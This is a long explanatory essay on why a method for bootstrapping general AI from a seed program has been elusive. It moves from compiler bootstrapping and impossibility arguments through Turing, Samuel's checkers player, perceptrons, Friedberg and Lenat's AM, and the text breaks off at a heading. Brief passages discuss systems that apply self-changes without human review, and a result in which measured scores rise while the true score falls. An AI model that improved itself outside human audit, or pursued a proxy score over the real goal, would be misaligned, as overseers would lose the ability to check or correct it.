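# Why a bootstrapping method for general artificial intelligence has been hard to find

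## What the objection says and what would answer it

In computing, bootstrapping means using a small working system to build a larger one of the same kind. A bootstrapping method for artificial intelligence would be a procedure by which a program of limited ability uses that ability to gain more, and repeats this until it reaches general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system does only one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing checkers. The program that starts the process is called the seed program. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the related term "seed AI", which the discussion site LessWrong defines as a program that begins with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reasons at a human level or beyond. Alan Turing's "child machine",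 which people would educate as they do a child, is an older version of the same idea.

Bootstrapping from a seed program is attractive because nobody would have to write an adult mind by hand. Critics object that nobody can say how such a program would get from narrow ability to general intelligence (the no-known-method objection). Some defenders reply that a working seed program is possible but must be far larger than any narrow program (the size reply). Whether these positions conflict depends on how strong a claim the critic is making and on what the defender thinks has to be large.

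### What the compiler example hides

The standard example of successful bootstrapping is the compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often want to write the compiler for a new language in that language, but at first nothing exists to translate it. So they use a language the machine already handles to write a small compiler that accepts only a core of the new language. Then they write a larger compiler using just that core, and the small one translates it. From then on, the larger compiler can translate its own source code, and each version can translate the next.

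Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes an extreme case. Guix, a project that distributes free software, builds more than 22,000 packages starting from hex0, a 357-byte program that does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Hex0 can build itself from its own source. It then builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on through simple C compilers to GCC, the main compiler of the GNU system. A reader could take this as proof that a tiny program can grow into almost anything.

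But almost none of the finished system comes from the seed. People wrote the source code for every later stage, including about 5,000 lines of C for one intermediate program, Mes. The build also relies on a helper program of about 25 MiB, some 73,000 times the size of the seed. Without new source files, hex0 could rebuild itself forever and never produce a C compiler. Compiler bootstrapping converts work that people have already done from one form into another, whereas a bootstrapping method for intelligence would need the seed to write the next source file itself.

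### The weak and the strong form

The weak form of the objection is that nobody has found a method, and one working example would overturn it. The strong form is that no method can exist. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces how critics moved from the weak form to the strong one. Learning programs kept improving for a while and would then "run out of steam" at a disappointing level, and some critics concluded that the very idea of an endlessly self-improving machine was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that many particular machines stall this way but questions the inference that all possible machines must. That seems right, because a run of failed designs is good evidence that the problem is hard but rather poor evidence about designs nobody has tried.

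Hall also distinguishes reaching human-level intelligence from improving without limit, two goals that critics tend to merge. A system might reach human level, and even build another system as good as itself, but be unable to keep improving indefinitely. A bootstrapping method only has to reach general intelligence, so a proof that unlimited self-improvement is impossible could be sound without ruling out such a method.

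The strong form of the objection has better support than a record of failure. Every learner must have an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others before it sees any data. The stronger this bias, the faster the learner learns, but the fewer areas it can learn about. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be limited in scope. Hall replies that individual scientists have this trouble too, but the scientific community tries many biases and keeps the ones that fit some part of the world. This defeats the claim of impossibility, but Hall does not explain how a program could run such a search with a practical amount of computation, so the weak form of the objection remains.

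Other critics have looked for a proof. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out several candidates. In one, a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then can. Because the program did the rewriting itself, the argument goes, it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that no chess program could get better by playing against itself.

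*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a more technical attempt, the "Ingenia Theorem". In the theorem, a learner receives samples of situations paired with behaviours and must find a program, below a set length, that picks a fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. The theorem's proponents argue that this task is intractable, meaning no procedure can do it in feasible time in general, and infer that human-like AI cannot come from learning by example. Even if the theorem is true, the inference needs a further premise, because a learning problem can be intractable across all possible sources of examples but manageable for the one source that matters here, human behaviour.

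The clearest result concerns an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. Ideally the gate would never accept a false improvement and never reject a real one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can do both for every possible program. Suppose the current program *p* outputs 0, and any program that outputs 1 counts as better. We can then build a candidate *q* that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts *q*, or 1 if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, because *q* is no better than *p* if the gate accepts it and is a real improvement if the gate rejects it.

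This rules out a perfect gate, but not self-improvement. A system can still get better with a cautious gate that accepts only the changes it can verify, even if that gate rejects many good ones. Moser and colleagues also show that some guarantees return if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a finite list of proposals. Testing every proposal then finds an improvement if the list contains one. But "improvement" here means a higher measured score, and they construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls.

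### Four things that could be massive

"The program must be massive" sounds like a claim about the length of the program's text, which is best measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The letters "ab" repeated sixteen times have low complexity because a short instruction can generate them, whereas 32 characters picked at random usually have no description much shorter than themselves. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed exactly in general, but the length of any program that produces the object is an upper limit.

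Nobody knows the minimum size of a seed program, as Yampolskiy points out, and if it were very small, brute-force search might find it. It would have to be far smaller than Guix's 357-byte seed, because there are 2<sup>2856</sup> possible strings of that length, a number with about 860 digits.

Kolmogorov complexity also supplies an argument for the strong form. Suppose a seed program rewrites itself over and over with no input and no randomness. Anyone can then specify version *n* by giving the seed and the number *n*, so

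K(version *n*) ≤ K(seed) + O(log *n*).

Yampolskiy reports a proof along these lines by Mahoney. A million rounds add only about 20 bits, so a seed with a short description still has a short one afterward. However, the bound limits description length, which is different from ability. A few lines of code can search every possible chess game, given an enormous amount of time. The bound also doesn't apply to a seed that takes in data, because the data add bits of their own.

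Three other things might have to be large instead: the knowledge people supply, such as facts, rules and worked examples; the parameters, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts; or compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, together with the data those operations process. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. At eight bits each, 35 billion parameters fill 35 gigabytes. The size reply makes a different claim for each of the three.

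| What has to be large | How to count it | What the size reply then claims |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Bits in the shortest working program | Intelligence has many separate parts, and someone must write them all |
| Supplied knowledge | Facts, rules and examples from people | A modest learner would take off once people had told it enough |
| Learned parameters | Numbers that training sets | A short training program will do, but what it produces must be big |
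| Compute and data | Arithmetic operations; volume of data | The method may be simple and already known, and nobody has run it at sufficient scale |

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives a reason to expect a lot of program text. It describes general intelligence as "a complex supersystem" of specialised, interdependent processes. The opposing intuition is just as common. In *The Baby Bootstrap?* (2005), a thread on the technology news site Slashdot, one commenter doubted that the mind's unconscious skills would be hard to code if anyone knew the mechanism. Another suggested that nobody knows the mechanism because it is "extremely complicated".

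Neural networks make it possible for both to be right. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, separates the fixed elements of a learning system, such as code it cannot modify, from learned elements such as parameters and knowledge. Before training, the program is the fixed code, which may be short, but the trained program includes every parameter and is enormous. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still at most that of the training code, the data and any random choices combined, so if the code is short, nearly all the bulk must have come from the data or random choices.

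The size reply also answers the weak objection better if parameters or compute were what was missing, because people can then test it by making the same thing bigger. Knowing that the program text must be huge is little help to someone who does not know what to write.

### Three tests for a bootstrapping method

Any attempt has to get its corrections from somewhere. In a closed loop the system supplies both its own examples and its own judgement of success. An external check is a source of correction outside the system: the rules of a game, a proof checker, an experiment, a person. Zenil and colleagues show why the difference matters. Let a model with output distribution Q train a successor R purely to imitate it. The successor's expected loss is

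H(Q) + D<sub>KL</sub>(Q‖R),

where H(Q), the unpredictability of the old model's output, is fixed, and the second term measures how far R differs from Q. That term is never negative and reaches zero only when R equals Q. Perfect training therefore yields an exact copy. A chess program that plays itself is in a different position, since it generates all the games but the rules decide who won.

Schaul defines a closed system differently and allows it to contain a proof checker. Whether the system counts as closed matters less than whether the learner can manipulate the checker's verdict. Under either definition, a system needs trustworthy feedback on far more than chess or proofs to become general, and he finds no existing way of training language models that provides enough of it without outside help.

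Three questions apply to any attempt. Does ability spread to tasks nobody prepared? Do gains continue without people adding to the system? Is the improved system better at improving itself?

Spread distinguishes a bootstrapping method from a good narrow learner. A checkers program can go from novice to champion without getting better at anything else. Hall found that early AI systems that learned from experience could not learn outside a preset area, while those that were general "learned" because people programmed them. The first group lacked spread. The second had some generality but depended on its programmers for every gain, much as the compiler chain does.

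It is easy to overstate how independent a system is from people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic signal judges changes while people audit the results, and those that generate, validate and apply changes with no human review. In nearly all the surveyed work, people at least audit the results. More AI participation in research does not establish independence either. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a claim of autonomous improvement has to specify how much people still do, and where. An independent system may use a proof checker or a laboratory instrument, but it cannot need people to keep adding code, knowledge or corrections.

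Another problem is knowing when a learner can safely stop consulting its teacher. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example. A learner must discover a hidden yes-or-no rule about numbers, and asks about 3, 5 and 6, which in binary are 011, 101 and 110. The answers are no, yes, yes. Both "the last two digits differ" and "the first digit is 1" fit these answers, but they disagree about the number 1, or 001. A learner that stopped asking at that point might apply the wrong rule in everything it did next. Lu proves that a learner can know when to stop if someone supplies the right description of the possible rules, but that no general procedure can extract such a description from arbitrary programs. Lu states that this sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

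In recursive self-improvement, the improver itself improves, so the system gets "better at getting better", in Yampolskiy's phrase. His example of a system without this ability is an optimising compiler run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the next 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The compiler runs faster but learns no new optimisations. Even a system that gets better at research may slow down, because the remaining problems are harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore separates the gain in research ability that feeds back into further research from the falling return on effort as the frontier advances. Progress could slow because the gain is small or because returns are falling.

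A system could fail this test and still reach general intelligence if a fixed learning procedure were good enough. Passing requires both a rising score and a control to compare it with. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, counts a gain as self-improvement only when it is measured against a control lineage. For recursive improvement, the natural control is the old improver, given the same task and compute as the new one.

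## 1948 to 1969: The child machine and the first learning programs

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long a program a machine would need to pass for a person in typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing leaned toward the low end and believed the higher kinds of thinking used very little of that storage, so he doubted the machine would need more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, at least against a blind questioner. He estimated the contents of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that size.

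Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace for fifty years would produce

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits,

or roughly 130 megabytes, if they never threw anything away. He did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. Computer parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought the machines probably needed no more speed. What was missing was the program text.

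Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could easily write something like it. Education would take about as much work as it does for a human child. Hall puts that at less than 1 per cent of the labour of writing the adult mind directly, since twenty years of one adult's part-time attention would replace 3,000 years of programming.

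The saving depends on the child program being small, which Turing hoped would be the case but offered no evidence for. He also considered a much larger child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. This machine would store facts, conjectures and statements from its teacher. If the teacher told it to do its homework, and it had already stored as a fact that everything the teacher says is true, it would derive the command and start work.

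Turing said that education could not consist only of rewards and punishments. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil gets at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. At one signal a second for sixteen hours a day, sending a billion bits would take about 48 years. Turing therefore wanted to use rewards to teach the machine a simple language, and then teach it everything else through that language.

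People would also have to improve the original child machine, which would learn but not rewrite its own program. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could often think of a fix. Turing built one such machine and taught it "a few things", but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

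### How complexity might grow

Turing also asked whether a machine could keep producing ideas once someone had given it one. His comparison was a nuclear pile, in which each incoming neutron sets off others. If each idea leads on average to *k* more, one idea produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

when *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.8 the total is five ideas, and with *k* at 1 or above it grows without limit. Turing thought that most human minds were below this critical point and a few above it. He did not know how to build a machine above it, and described the comparison as something that tends to produce belief rather than a convincing argument.

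The mathematician John von Neumann had already given a more exact example of a threshold in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture that considered machines that build other machines. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones. This is surprising because a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so one would expect every machine to be more complicated than anything it builds.

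Von Neumann resolved the puzzle with a design in three parts. Part A builds whatever a description specifies. Part B copies descriptions. Part C has A build the new machine, then has B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine. Given a description of A, B and C together, this assembly builds a complete replica of itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself.

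The description can also include another device, F, which the machine then builds too. A random change to the part describing F alters what the machine makes without stopping it from reproducing, so the change can be passed on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a version of this. It also proved that a machine's specification must contain a minimum amount of information to keep its descendants from degenerating.

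This is an early argument similar to the size reply, in that a seed must be complicated enough before it can grow. But the lecture gave no figure for the threshold, and it was about reproduction, which bacteria manage without general intelligence. Von Neumann also pointed out that building a larger machine takes a larger description. His design can copy and carry out that description, but the new content has to come from somewhere else, just as each stage of the compiler chain needs new source code. In nature, it comes from mutation and selection. Mühlenbein recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks* that von Neumann doubted that teaching a machine would be enough to produce intelligence.

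McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed self-improvement fifth among seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested ten people for two months. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some schemes for this deserved further study, but they described none of them. Like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was that people could not write the programs, although the computers of the day might also be too slow and have too little memory.

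The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the best-known argument for what would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

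Good's argument assumes a machine that is already better than people at everything, which is what a bootstrapping method would have to produce. It also assumes that the gains from one machine to the next don't shrink too quickly. If the first successor is 50 per cent better than the original, the next is 25 per cent better than that, and each later gain is half the one before, then every machine designs a better one, but ability levels off at about 2.4 times where it started.

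### Learning to play checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built the most successful learning program of the period and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He saw two ways to make a machine learn. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He expected this to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that anyone could build then were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. The other was to organise a program to learn one particular thing. Samuel chose the second way because it was feasible in the 1950s, although people would have to reprogram the machine for each new use.

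A program can't play checkers by examining every possible game. Samuel put the number of move choices at about 10<sup>40</sup>, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries even at three choices per nanosecond. His program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and worked backward, assuming its opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features, which were numbers calculated from the board, such as how freely each side could move or how well it controlled the centre.

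In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with the scores it had computed by looking ahead. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program could in effect look six moves ahead with the computation of a three-move search. It then stored the new score, so later searches could reach further still. After the program had saved about 53,000 positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, because the same positions seldom came up twice there. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

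His other method changed the weights. On each turn the program compared the score its formula gave a position with the score it got by looking ahead from there. If the formula gave 4 and looking ahead gave 7, the formula had probably undervalued the position, so the program gave more weight to features that had raised the score and less to features that had lowered it. The program could therefore learn on every move, without waiting to see who won.

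This is nearly circular, since the program corrected its formula using the same formula applied further ahead. Samuel noticed that a formula could make the two scores agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. To prevent this, he set the term for the difference in pieces by hand and did not let learning alter it. He noted that if that term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to get better at giving its pieces away.

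The program practiced by playing against itself. One version, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. After 28 games, people described the program as a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it.

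That result refutes the simple objection that a program can never outdo its programmer. But Samuel had supplied the features. The program used 16 at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that seemed least useful with others from the list. Samuel agreed that the program ought to invent its own features, but wrote that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised". He had tried several abstract ways of scoring a board that ignored ordinary checkers concepts, but none worked. He could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use well enough to program them. He also could not simply try every combination, because combining each pair of 27 simple features in four ways would have added 1,404 more.

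The routines Samuel listed add up to roughly 6,800 instructions. At 36 bits each, the whole program took about 245,000 bits, or one four-thousandth of Turing's estimate. The part that adjusted the weights took only 650 instructions. A small program could learn well once a person had chosen which features it should weigh.

### What a perceptron could and could not learn

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, pursued the networks that Samuel had set aside. In Rosenblatt's perceptron, each detector had fixed, often random connections to some of the squares in a picture. An output unit multiplied each detector's signal by a weight, added up the results and a constant called the bias, and produced a 1 if the total was above zero and a 0 otherwise. Training changed only the output unit's weights and bias.

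In its standard form, the learning rule is

new weights = old weights + (*t* − *y*) × inputs,

where *t* is the correct answer and *y* is the perceptron's answer. The bias changes in the same way, as if its input were always 1. Take three detectors with weights 0, 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. A picture that should get the answer 1 turns on the first and third detectors, so the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The total is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the perceptron wrongly answers 0. Since *t* − *y* is 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights, giving 1, 1 and 0, and raises the bias to 1. The same picture now produces a total of 2, and the answer is right. The second weight stays as it was because its detector was off and had no part in the mistake.

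Mathematicians soon proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, this rule finds one after a finite number of corrections. The guarantee does not apply when no such setting exists.

In 1958, at a demonstration organised by the US Navy, which funded the work, an IBM 704 computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after fifty trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected machines of this kind to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their own existence. Nothing in the perceptron's learning rule showed how learning to sort cards would lead to any of these.

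In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler judged that random machines such as Rosenblatt's were relatively poor at identifying patterns. Their own program produced its own feature detectors, a step Samuel had been unable to automate, but it did so only for pattern recognition.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that some simple distinctions were out of reach. One was parity, whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd. The smallest case has just two squares, with one detector for each. Let the weights be *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the bias *b*. The answer must be 0 when neither square is black, 1 when exactly one is, and 0 when both are:

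*b* ≤ 0  
*w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* > 0  
*w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0  
*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and last gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no amount of training will find weights that work. Minsky and Papert proved that, for pictures of any size, a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every square. Someone has to supply that detector before training begins.

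They also showed that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small region cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. One example is a figure made of three long parallel lines, one above another, with either the top pair or the bottom pair joined at each end. The figure is connected if different pairs are joined at the two ends, but if the same pair is joined at both, one line is left on its own. When the lines are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so switching which pair is joined at one end changes the total by the same amount whichever pair is joined at the other. Starting from a figure in two pieces, switching either end alone connects it, so either switch must raise the total above zero for the perceptron to classify the figure correctly. Making both switches must then raise the total higher still, even though the figure is in two pieces again.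 Detectors that cover scattered squares don't solve the problem either, if the number of squares each one covers stays fixed as pictures grow.

These proofs apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A machine with an extra layer between the detectors and the output can compute parity, but researchers had no established method for training it, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the work to more layers would be fruitless. Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, says that the book effectively killed the field for many years, until a 1986 paper on training several layers revived it. Deep networks, which learn their own feature detectors, descend from the perceptron, so the proofs, though correct about the 1958 machine, were poor evidence about what could be developed from it.

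### When learning did worse than luck

Samuel's program and the perceptron adjusted numbers inside a structure that people had designed. Richard Friedberg tried something closer to a seed program that writes itself. In the summer of 1957, he worked at IBM on a machine that would find its own programs by trial and error. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quoted him as saying that people must either reduce activities such as translation to an exact science or build machines "that can do things without being told precisely how".

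Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman's programs were 64 instructions long. The teacher set a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits (giving 1 only if both are 1), and reported whether the program had succeeded. The learner kept a score for the instructions that might occupy each of the 64 places. When a program worked, its instructions gained credit and became more likely to appear in later programs. Friedberg hoped that good instructions would gradually collect in the right places.

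The machine did solve some extremely simple problems. But Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times longer than drawing a new random program each time would have.

Minsky gave two explanations. One was the "mesa phenomenon". Methods that improve a solution by small steps work only if most steps make it slightly better or slightly worse, because those differences show which direction to take. Changing one instruction in a program usually has no effect on whether it works, but occasionally it makes the program work or fail. With no slope to follow, the learner tested one near-copy of a failed program after another, whereas blind search would have tried an unrelated program each time.

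Minsky called the other the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which instructions deserve the credit when a program works. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if earlier ones have computed the right result, so scoring it separately reveals little. Minsky thought credit belonged to groups of instructions that do a job together. Checkers has the same problem, because a win follows from dozens of moves. Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, doubted that a bare win, loss or draw carried enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. Turing had made a similar point about rewards and punishments. Samuel partly avoided the problem by getting a correction from nearly every move.

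In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the design by changing how the machine generated and scored instructions and by giving it some useful ones to start with. The machine then did only slightly worse than chance. They compared it with machines that kept no scores and concluded that grading individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had only brought the machine closer to blind search by making its search more random, and he wanted to see it beat chance before anyone credited it with learning. Minsky's argument is stronger, because a learning method that does worse than guessing has not yet been shown to learn anything useful.

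The team had more success when they split problems into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty. But as Minsky noted, that demonstration did not use the reward mechanism. Splitting problems matters because the number of tries a blind search needs multiplies when tasks are combined. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reported that Friedberg's technique had needed several hundred thousand tries, and estimated that a program for two tasks combined might take a million hours of computer time. If a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing each of two unrelated tasks, it has about one chance in 90 billion of doing both. A machine that can keep the first solution and then search for the second needs only about 600,000 tries.

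Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was as close to his ultimate goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

### Whether a first step shows there is a path

Friedberg's comparison can be read as hopeful or discouraging. Static electricity and radio belong to the same branch of physics, so the paper and the comb were a beginning of sorts, but nobody who saw the paper stick to the comb could have known that or had any idea what to do next.

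The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, thought that getting a computer to do something well was usually a much bigger step than getting it to do it at all. People who have taken the first step tend to assume that the second only takes more technical effort, a mistake he called the fallacy of the first step. His best-known example, from 1960, was a short story in which a boy finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Having translated thousands of simpler sentences wouldn't help a program with this one, because it still wouldn't know the sizes of things.

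The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general criticism of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). If any success counts as progress toward the goal, Dreyfus wrote, then the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flying to the moon. Climbing brings him nearer to the moon but can't get him there. For Dreyfus, programs that played games and solved puzzles were successes of this kind, and their makers had assumed that intelligence was a continuous scale that machines could keep moving along.

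Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had made that assumption openly in their collection *Computers and Thought* (1963). They granted that existing programs were at the low end of the scale, but argued that nobody had produced evidence of a barrier higher up. This answers the strong form of the objection that no method was known, but not Bar-Hillel's and Dreyfus's point that the early successes were no evidence of a route to general intelligence.

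Some defenders answered with new results. In 1967 Dreyfus, who had scorned chess programs, lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written mainly by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. AI researchers greatly enjoyed his loss. The game showed that Dreyfus had underrated chess programs, but it didn't answer the first-step objection, because Mac Hack could only play chess.

Minsky had published the most substantial answer before Dreyfus wrote. He thought an intelligent machine would probably need many mechanisms arranged in hierarchies, and he did not expect steady improvement by any one simple mechanism to produce an efficient general problem solver. He also thought no learning method would be very general unless it could build on its own earlier results. Training should start with a problem the machine can solve using what it already has, and each later problem should be solvable by fairly simple combinations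 of the methods it has just learned. The only alternatives Minsky saw to such training were "advanced resources, given initially" and exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

That at least describes what a path would look like. A graded course of problems requires a great deal of supplied knowledge, because someone has to arrange the lessons. Advanced initial resources mean a large program, and imitating evolution takes enormous amounts of compute. But Minsky did not have a course that led to general intelligence, or a learner that could follow one. Nor did John McCarthy, who in 1958 had proposed the Advice Taker, a program meant to learn from what people told it. In 1969, as Hall recounts, McCarthy wrote that people might not realise how far AI still was from programs that learn from experience as well as humans do.

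### The programs and the three tests

The table applies the three tests for a bootstrapping method to the programs of the period.

| Program | Does ability spread to new tasks? | Do gains continue without people? | Does it get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers player | No, it learned only checkers | Through self-play, but only by reweighting features that Samuel had supplied | No, Samuel revised the learning method himself |
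| Rosenblatt's perceptron | It could classify new pictures, but only by the distinction it had been trained on | No, each correction needed an example with a known answer | No, the learning rule stayed the same |
| Friedberg's machine | Its programs could express many different tasks, but it solved only very simple ones | An automatic teacher judged success, but people had to prime the machine and split up the problems | No, later changes came from Friedberg's team |

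Samuel's program improved its own play, but Samuel had to improve the way it learned, which took more work than the last column shows. In the first of two series of games, Alpha learned quickly but erratically, and Samuel diagnosed the causes. When an opponent blundered, the program had credited its own formula, so he made it adjust the formula less when a position turned out better than predicted. New features had come to dominate the formula on too little evidence, so he had the program add one every 32 moves instead of every eight. He also changed how far back the program looked when assigning credit, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its formula. In the second series Alpha lost four of its first 28 games, compared with twelve in the first series, although Samuel cautioned that the two figures were not strictly comparable.

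## 1976 to 2023: Lenat's discovery programs and the turn to hand-built knowledge

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to automate the two jobs that Samuel had done by hand: supplying the concepts and improving the learning method. His first program, AM, invented its own mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, also revised the rules it used to invent them. Lenat then began Cyc, a forty-year attempt to give a program enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

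### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program with no particular problem to solve. It searched elementary mathematics for anything that rated as interesting under its own rules. It began with 115 concepts, including sets, equality and union, but no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a frame, a data structure with about 25 labelled slots for things such as its definition, examples and generalisations. Most of the slots started empty, and AM worked by filling them.

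To do this it had 242 heuristics, rules of thumb for what to try in a given situation. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept with empty slots, or add a task to a list called the agenda. Each task came with reasons for doing it, which AM combined into a score. AM took the task with the highest score, ran the relevant heuristics, usually for ten or twenty seconds, and went back to the agenda. When Lenat made it alternate between the best task and a random one, it ran half as fast, about what one would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing.

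Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, explained how AM got from sets toward numbers. One early task was to find examples of equal sets. AM tested random pairs, and almost none were equal. A heuristic recommended looking for a looser version of any test that nearly always fails, so AM went to work on the definition of equality. In simplified form, the definition was that two lists are equal if both are empty, or if

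- their first elements are equal, and
- the rest of one list equals the rest of the other.

Another heuristic deleted one of the two conditions. Without the second, the test only checks whether two lists start with the same element, which isn't very useful. But deleting the first leaves a test that removes one element at a time from each list and checks that both run out together, which is how AM found the concept of "same length".

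It then looked for a function *f* that would turn the new test back into the old one, so that

*x* and *y* have the same length if and only if *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*y*).

Replacing every element of a list with the same mark turns any list of three things into three identical marks. These standard lists can serve as the whole numbers, which AM reached on its 44th task.

AM discovered multiplication on its 57th task. It took two collections, replaced each element of the first with a copy of the second, and merged the result, so collections of three and four elements produced one of twelve. It later arrived at multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition. Because the four definitions unexpectedly agreed, AM gave multiplication a high score, which led it to related tasks such as finding the divisors of a number.

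A heuristic about extreme cases then led AM to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, and 24 with exactly two. The 11 it found with three divisors were all perfect squares whose square roots had two divisors. AM treated this as more than a coincidence and raised the score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user told it to call them primes.

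A few tasks later AM conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is a central theorem of arithmetic. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and predicted that it would be "cute but useless". AM had checked only about twenty examples in each case, since it could not prove anything.

### Why AM ran out of ideas

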